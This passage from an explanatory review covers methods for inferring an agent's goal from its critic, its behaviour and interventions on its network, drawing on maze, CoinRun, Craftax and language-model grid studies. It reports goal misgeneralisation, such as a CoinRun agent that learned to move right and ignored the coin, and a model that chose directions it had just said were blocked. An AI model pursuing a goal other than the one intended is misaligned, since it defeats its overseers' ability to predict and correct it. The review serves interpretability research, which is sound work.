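| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The agent still values red, although the second stage never rewarded it. Its preference for crosses is stronger, and it values black only half as much as it would have without the first stage. It would tend to choose a red ring over a black one, even though its latest goal was black. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents. Goals persisted from earlier training, repeated features gained value, and existing values inhibited new ones.

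The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. It did better than a version that considered only the last stage, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not describe the effects of order very accurately.

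This is good support for a feature-based form in these mazes. However, Brown and Young built every object from a colour and a shape, so they already knew which features to use. In a game played from images, the observer has no such list, and the agent may use features that no person would think of. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work on colour and shape, for instance, the feature that mattered was a single colour channel. Brown and Young also used one algorithm, one type of network and one random seed for each training history, and they note that goals elsewhere may not break down into a sum. Their scores came from behaviour, so the study doesn't establish that an observer could read the same weights from a critic.

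### A single target state

The strongest common assumption is that the agent is trying to reach one state. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) uses this assumption to imitate an expert from a single demonstration. The system infers which state the expert was trying to reach, then gives that state as the goal to a policy that can reach many states.

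The state an expert visits most often isn't necessarily its goal. Suppose half of all random paths through a building cross the hallway, only 1% reach a particular cupboard, and an expert's path includes both. Wantlin and colleagues model an expert as choosing a path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's reward, divided by a term Z_g that adjusts for how easy goal g is to reach. If a path's reward is 1 when it visits the goal and 0 otherwise, Z_g is 1 + 0.5(e − 1) ≈ 1.86 for the hallway and 1 + 0.01(e − 1) ≈ 1.02 for the cupboard. The expert's path is therefore about 1.8 times as likely if the goal is the cupboard as if it is the hallway. Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method infers the right distribution over goals if experts behave this way, and that an earlier method without the adjustment can imitate the wrong policy.

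The method worked well on simulated robots that had to reach a position. It also outperformed earlier methods at imitating a four-legged robot trained to run, jump or flip. These behaviors are not naturally target states, so Wantlin and colleagues extended the definition of a goal to include the robot's speed and rotation as well as its position. They acknowledge that not every reward function amounts to reaching a goal, and that a more complex task may need a richer goal space or several subgoals.

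An observer with a value function can apply the single-target assumption directly. Suppose a critic for the original corridor gives the cells values of 0.66, 0.70, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.97. Inverting the Bellman equation with γ = 0.9 gives rewards of 0.03, −0.056, 0.039, 0.017 and 0.97. These rewards reproduce the values exactly, but the first four are only noise. Taken literally, they would mean the agent dislikes cell 2 and mildly likes cells 1, 3 and 4.

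Now suppose the observer assumes that one cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A cell d steps from that target should then have a value of 0.9^d. For each possible target, the observer can compare these predictions with the critic's values and add up the squared differences, then choose the target with the smallest total. The middle column below gives the results. The last column repeats the calculation for an agent with equal goals in cells 1 and 5, whose exact values are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

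| Assumed target | Squared error, noisy values with one goal | Squared error, exact values with two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.281 | 0.148 |
| Cell 2 | 0.216 | 0.110 |
| Cell 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Cell 4 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Cell 5 | 0.003 | 0.148 |

For the noisy values, cell 5 fits best, with less than a tenth of cell 4's error, and the four small false rewards disappear. For the two-goal values, the best fit is cell 3, which is the worst possible answer because it has the lowest value in the corridor and an agent that starts there always leaves. Letting the size of the reward vary doesn't help, because cells 2 and 4 then tie for the best fit, and neither is a goal.

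An error of 0.108 over five cells means the predictions are typically off by about 0.15, compared with about 0.02 for the correct fit. An observer who knows that the critic is usually accurate to within 0.03 should reject every single-target explanation of the two-goal values. An observer who reports only the best-fitting cell would not detect that the single-target assumption is wrong, and neither would one whose critic could easily be off by 0.15. The assumption is therefore much safer when the observer has an independent estimate of the critic's accuracy.

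A weaker assumption is that the reward is sparse, meaning that only a small, unspecified number of states have any. The observer can then invert the values to get rewards and discard those below some threshold. A threshold of 0.1 correctly leaves cell 5 for the noisy values and both ends for the two-goal values. But the observer must know the dynamics, and rapid changes in the critic's error can push false rewards above any reasonable threshold.

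Many training rewards are not sparse either. Brown and Young's agents received 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. Reward shaping can also spread a single reward over the whole environment without changing the optimal policy. In such cases, assuming sparsity is better understood as a preference for the simplest description of the goal than as a claim about the agent's training rewards.

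### Value as a distance

In a large environment, the observer can't calculate 0.9^d for every pair of states, because the distances are unknown. An alternative is to require the value function to behave like a distance, whatever the distances turn out to be. The appropriate kind is a quasimetric, which is never negative, is 0 from a state to itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

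Unlike an ordinary distance, the number of steps between two states can depend on direction. Jumping off a ledge may take one step, while climbing back up takes twenty. If an agent can get from s to w in 3 steps and from w to g in 4, then g is at most 7 steps from s, so the value of s for goal g must be at least γ⁷. A learned value function that gives s a lower value for g must contain an error.

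If we also require that some available step always brings the agent one step closer to the target, the target is the only peak. That would rule out false attractors like those in Dash's grid, where the agent stopped or circled in the wrong place. The requirement constrains the values without specifying the goal, so the observer doesn't need to list candidate goals.

Wantlin and colleagues use a related idea. Their critic is the distance between a learned representation of the current state and action and a learned representation of the goal. They chose this form to train goal-reaching policies, and their results don't test whether it helps an observer interpret an unknown agent.

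The assumption fails when the goal isn't to reach a single target. With two equal goals, the values fit the distance to the nearer one, which no single target matches. With two goals that have different rewards, or a pit to avoid, the values don't fit a simple distance. The assumption also doesn't let us distinguish an agent that wants to stay within a temperature range from one that wants to reach it once, since both had values of 10 × 0.9^d.

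When the dynamics are random, reading the value as a step count can also give the wrong distance, because the value depends on the spread of arrival times as well as their average. Suppose one route always takes three steps and another takes either one or five, with equal chance. Both take three steps on average, but with γ = 0.9 the first is worth 0.729 and the second (0.9 + 0.590) / 2 ≈ 0.745.

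### Goals written as programs

Some goals depend on the order of events. If the goal is to bounce a ball off a wall and then land it in a bin, the final state isn't enough to tell whether the agent achieved it, because the ball is in the bin whether or not it bounced. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues represent such goals as short programs that take a record of events and return a score. The programs can check that something happened at least once, that a condition held at the end, or that several things happened in sequence.

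They asked people to invent goals for a game in which the player launches a ball past objects such as bins, conveyor belts and portals. One participant awarded 5 points for getting the ball over the conveyors without touching the portal and 10 for landing it in the top bin, and deducted 5 for hitting the portal. They collected 394 goals, along with each participant's attempts to achieve their own.

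For 354 of these goals, Davidson and colleagues tried to infer which goal a set of attempts was aimed at. They scored shots at every combination of 100 power levels and 360 angles, blurred the scores slightly so that near misses earned some credit, and assumed that people chose better shots more often. Given two to eight candidate goals, the method picked the right one substantially more often than chance, though they describe it as "far from perfect".

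The experiment shows that goals of this form can support inference, but it avoids two of the hardest parts. The method chose from a short list instead of searching the space of programs, a search that Davidson and colleagues leave for future work. Each attempt was also a single decision, so the value of a shot was its score, and there was no need to separate reward from expected future reward, which is the central difficulty in reading a value function.

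An open-ended search would need a preference for shorter programs, which brings back Mindermann and Armstrong's objection to simplicity. The objection is much weaker if the observer fixes the planner first. Suppose the observer assumes that the agent usually chooses better actions, and sees it walk right four times from cell 1 to cell 5. A reward of 0 everywhere is the shortest program, but an agent with that planner and reward would step at random, so the observed path would have a probability of 1/16. The reward "1 in cell 5" is a slightly longer program, but it can make the path almost certain. Simplicity can then help to choose the reward, because the assumption about the planner has already excluded the degenerate planner-reward pairs.

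Another way to give goals more structure is to record why the agent values something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes treating the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the agent cares about. In the paper's example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. If she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, and flu is worth −10 to her, then being vaccinated is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, even if it has no intrinsic value to her. An observer who took the 1.5 for a reward would miss that what she cares about is avoiding the flu.

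The assumption also helps predict how an agent would value things it has never encountered. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it threatens his health. But working out how much of a value is instrumental requires knowing what the agent believes, as does inverting the Bellman equation. If Miriam thought the vaccine was useless and still valued it at 1.5, all of that value would be intrinsic.

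### Learning the assumption from other agents

An observer who doesn't trust any of these forms could instead train many agents with known rewards, collect their value functions, and train a decoder network to predict the reward from the values. The observer then applies the decoder to the agent under investigation. Wantlin and colleagues do something similar with behaviour. They send their own policy to goals that the system selects, and train a second model to infer each goal from the resulting states and actions. Mindermann and Armstrong mention an early proposal to learn the planner as well, starting from a noisily rational one and adapting it to the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases.

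A decoder can learn regularities that nobody would think to write down, such as the typical errors of a particular kind of critic. This is an advantage over the hand-made fit in the corridor, which treats an error in any cell as equally likely. But the choice of training agents is then itself a structural assumption. If every training agent had a single target, a decoder that outputs one cell would still have to output one cell for the two-goal values, and unlike the explicit fit, it might not show an error large enough for anyone to notice.

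The labels may also be wrong, because the observer knows only which reward each agent trained on, and the agent may have acquired a different goal. If the collection included agents like the one in CoinRun, the observer would label their goal "get the coin", although they had learned to move right. The decoder would then learn to report the intended goal for agents that don't pursue it. In Brown and Young's mazes, labelling each agent with its latest training goal would similarly leave out the preferences that persisted from the first stage. To correct the labels, the observer would have to find out what each agent does when its possible goals conflict.

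## Testing an inferred goal against behaviour and interventions

An observer has to run an agent to find out what it does when its possible goals conflict. They can test an inferred goal by predicting what the agent will do in environments where rival goals would lead to different actions. If they think they have found the part of the network that represents the goal, they can also predict how changing that part will affect the agent's behaviour.

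A good fit to the values used to infer the goal doesn't test the inference, because some methods, such as inverting the Bellman equation, guarantee that fit. Predicting the values of cells left out of the fitting is slightly better because it can expose a bad structural assumption, but it still tests only a description of the critic.

### Building environments where the candidates disagree

Suppose an observer has narrowed the goal of an agent like the one in CoinRun to three candidates: get the coin, reach the tall wall, or go right. All three predicted the same moves in training, so the observer builds three new corridors and starts the agent in the middle of each.

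| New corridor | Get the coin | Reach the wall | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the left end, wall at the right | left | right | right |
| Wall at the left end, coin at the right | right | left | right |
| Coin and wall both at the left end | left | left | right |

The first two corridors are enough to tell the candidate goals apart, and the third is a check. An agent that goes left in both of the first two fits none of the candidates, so the test can also reject all of them.

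The new levels should otherwise look as much like the training levels as possible, because a confused agent's behaviour will not match any of the predictions. The observer can check that the agent is still competent by including some levels where the predicted behaviour is the same for every candidate goal. The observer should write the predictions down before running the agent, since it is easy to think of a goal that explains a path after seeing it.

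Agents aren't perfectly consistent, so each candidate goal should come with a probability for each move. Suppose that probability is 0.9 for the move the goal recommends and 0.1 for the other. If the agent chooses the coin over the wall in 55 of 100 trials, the odds favour the coin by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. But an agent with that goal should have chosen the coin about 90 times. An observer who compared the candidates only with each other would miss that a baseline with a probability of 0.5 for both moves fits these choices over 10¹⁷ times better than the coin does.

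The training goal is another useful baseline, because anyone can guess it without looking inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Mini and colleagues then placed it elsewhere and looked at about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate.

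The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so predicting that it will pursue its training goal is a strong baseline. An observer who inferred that the agent wanted to reach the corner would have been right at most 28.6% of the time, even though Mini and colleagues chose this network because it sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to the corner.

Predicting the agent's choice from three distances beat the baseline by 11 percentage points, with 82.4% accuracy on mazes left out of the fitting. The three were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. With about 1,000 mazes in each held-out set, a gain this large is very unlikely to be chance, though with 50 mazes it would have been borderline.

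The straight-line distance from the decision square shouldn't matter to an agent that maximises discounted reward, because only the number of steps counts. Leaving this distance out did lower the accuracy, but by only 0.7 points, so it is weak evidence about how the agent chooses.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Good predictions don't show what inside the network produces the behaviour. Mini and colleagues looked for a representation of the cheese about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to positions in the maze. In 11 channels, the high numbers moved when the cheese moved.

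They first replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the location was the same and in 40% when it was different. So the channels mostly affect behaviour through the location of the cheese, but they also carry something else.

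Next, they set a single activation in one channel to a large positive value, at the position where they wanted the agent to go. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path to that square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

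These figures are not success rates, because an agent that chose the right move with probability 0.695 at every step would follow a 10-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well for squares further from the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than the edits, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

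It is also unclear whether the edits changed the agent's goal. The channels may represent where the agent takes the cheese to be, in which case moving the high activation gives it a false belief and leaves its goal unchanged. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded how the presence of cheese changed the activations at the start of a maze, then subtracted that change throughout the maze. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, often behaving as it did when there was none. Adding the change instead had no effect, whereas it should have made the agent more inclined to seek cheese if it represented how much the agent wanted cheese. A clearer test of a goal edit would be to make the agent seek a different kind of object while its information about the maze stayed the same.

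A large edit can produce the predicted behaviour without recreating the state that normally produces it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared edits that steer language models with the changes that occur naturally when a model switches to the target task. In the two settings they tested, the edits were 77 and 26 times the size of the typical natural change and produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect. Edits of natural size did very little. Mini and colleagues tuned the size of their edits by hand, so their results may have the same problem.

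### Reflexes in Craftax and sub-goals in code

A maze agent has few goals to choose from. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush tried to redirect an agent in Craftax, a game similar to Crafter. He hoped to find a representation of the agent's current goal that he could overwrite. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and a memory of past observations, trained with PPO for a billion steps.

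Bush trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several plausible goals it was pursuing. They were very accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observations. In Craftax, what the agent can see and what it is carrying often make it obvious what to do next, so a probe can predict the next goal without the agent representing one. When he used the probes' directions to edit the activations, the agent did not pursue the other goals.

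Changing the weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on different rewards, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

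Bush concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which he could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that can be applied to a new goal. On this account, training on a reward for coal strengthens existing habits that help the agent gather coal. The copied weights were specific to each goal, and he found no common set that could direct the agent to an arbitrary target.

The evidence for the reflexes is stronger than the evidence against long-range reasoning. The probes were linear, so they could have missed a goal that the network encodes nonlinearly. Bush also cites earlier work that found long-range planning inside another agent trained without an explicit model of its environment. The weight experiment first trains the agent on the new goal, so it shows how small a change is enough to give the agent that goal, but it doesn't show that the original weights contained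 it. A more direct test would put the cows behind an obstacle that the agent can pass only by making a tool. An agent with only a cow-hunting reflex would walk up to the obstacle, while one that could plan for its new goal would make the tool.

The strongest positive result comes from a 32-billion-parameter language model that writes code. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) set three criteria in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* for calling an internal state a goal: it must be present before the action starts, persist while the action continues, and allow different means in different circumstances. They gave the model lists of two to four tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They looked for a representation of the next task in the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

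They found 122 attention heads whose combined output could be copied from one program into another. When they copied it from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same operation in C++ up to 96% of the time. The C++ version required different code, so the copied output conveyed what to do but not the steps for doing it, and the model adapted the steps to the new program in a way that a reflex could not.

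The result has limits. Another language model judged success and gave credit for partial matches. When the researchers prevented the 122 heads from reading the task, the model's performance stayed largely intact. It fell sharply only when they did this to 250 heads, so the 122 heads can carry the sub-goal, but the model has other ways to do so. The tasks were also written in the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading them and comparing them with its progress, so much of the goal may be in the prompt rather than stored inside the model.

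### A language model in a grid world

Researchers can also test a language-model agent against a goal they have given it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, 10 times each. The prompt showed the whole grid as text and asked for the shortest route to a goal square. The model reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers compared its moves with those of an optimal planner.

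On average, 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Every move was optimal in grids without internal walls, compared with 66.6% in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against rival goals such as "go to the top right", because an agent pursuing that goal would have done much worse after a rotation.

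Arghal and colleagues then added objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs this gap could be due to chance. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer who knew only the goal in the prompt would not have predicted the detours towards useless keys.

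To find out how the model represented the grid, they trained probes to identify the contents of each cell from its activations. A small neural network got about 70% of cells right, while a linear probe got no more than 39%. The decoded maps were blurry, but the most likely positions they gave for the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids.

They used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given its beliefs. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors come from wrong beliefs, but some matches must be coincidences, because there are only four moves and often more than one is optimal. Overall, more of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid (86.9%) than on the decoded map (82.5%), so the decoded maps leave out information that the model used.

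Another probe decoded the next ten moves at once. Using activations from just before the model started reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Using activations from after reasoning, it predicted the next move more accurately (66.5%, up from 41.5%) but did worse on longer sequences. Locations also became harder to decode. In each case, the decoded information was hard to use to control the model's actions. Replacing the activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers always did.

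These measurements show how well the model's actions fit a known goal and how well they fit the model's apparent beliefs and plans, but none of them uses a value function. The nearest thing to a value is the distance to the goal, which determines the optimal value here and which probes could estimate to within about three steps. The prompt states the goal, so the study doesn't test whether an observer could have discovered it.

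Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, inferred values for the same model from its choices in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They assumed that the model tends to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing.

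Okcu and colleagues also separated the value an agent loses by acting against its beliefs from the value it loses by being uncertain. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, and an agent believes the goal is on its right with probability 0.8 and on its left with probability 0.2. By the agent's estimate, going right is worth 0.8 on average and going left 0.2, so it loses 0.6 by going left. They call this loss the belief–action gap. Knowing where the goal is would be worth another 0.2, because the agent could then always get 1.

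In GPT-OSS-20B, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, even though the model's position became harder to decode. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. But the gap is calculated using inferred values that predict fewer than half of the model's actions, so errors in those values may account for some of it. Such errors less easily explain three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway.

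### Reading a failed test

Suppose an observer concludes from a critic that an agent wants the coin, and in a new maze the agent walks past it. If the agent is still competent and does this repeatedly, there are four main explanations:

- **Misread goal.** The values describe what the agent is after, but the observer drew the wrong conclusion from them.
- **Wrong beliefs.** The agent wants the coin but is mistaken about where it is or how to reach it.
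- **Separate policy.** The critic's values favour the coin, but the policy doesn't follow them.
- **No single goal.** The agent's choices depend on the situation in a way that no one goal can explain.

Each pair calls for a different observation.

| Explanations | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| Misread goal or wrong beliefs | Put the coin in plain view in a familiar layout. An agent with wrong beliefs will now take it, while one with a different goal will still walk past. |
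| Misread goal or separate policy | Follow the critic's values along the agent's path. If they rise as it leaves the coin behind, the observer misread them. If they fall, the policy isn't following them. |
| Misread goal or no single goal | Fit a new goal to half of the test mazes and predict the other half. If the observer misread the goal, some replacement will predict well. If there is no single goal, none will. |
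| Wrong beliefs or separate policy | Decode the agent's map and find the move with the highest value on it. An agent with wrong beliefs makes that move, while a separate policy often makes a worse one. |
| Wrong beliefs or no single goal | Correct the beliefs and repeat the test. Either the agent now goes for the coin consistently, or its choices still vary with the situation. |
| Separate policy or no single goal | Ignore the critic and compare the agent's choices with each other. A policy with its own goal ranks the targets consistently, while one with no single goal does not. |

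The CoinRun agent that walked through the end wall had a policy separate from its critic. A critic can be unreliable in a new maze, so the observer should also check whether the policy follows the critic in familiar levels.

An agent's choices can vary with the situation even if it has a single goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching either the cheese or the corner, after which the episode ends, and γ = 0.9. With the cheese 3 steps away and the corner 10, the cheese is worth 0.729 and the corner 0.349, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the distances are swapped, it goes to the corner. The same reward function explains both choices. Better evidence against a single goal would be a cycle, in which the agent reliably picks the cheese over a gem, the gem over a coin, and the coin over the cheese, all at equal distances. Brown and Young's agents were far from this extreme, since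 one score per object predicted their choices well.

Wrong beliefs can be hard to rule out, because the map a probe decodes may differ from the one the agent uses. Where possible, the observer should change what the agent can see rather than edit its activations. For GPT-OSS-20B, changing the written reasoning also works. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed the inserted text, while their edits to its activations during reasoning had only a limited effect.
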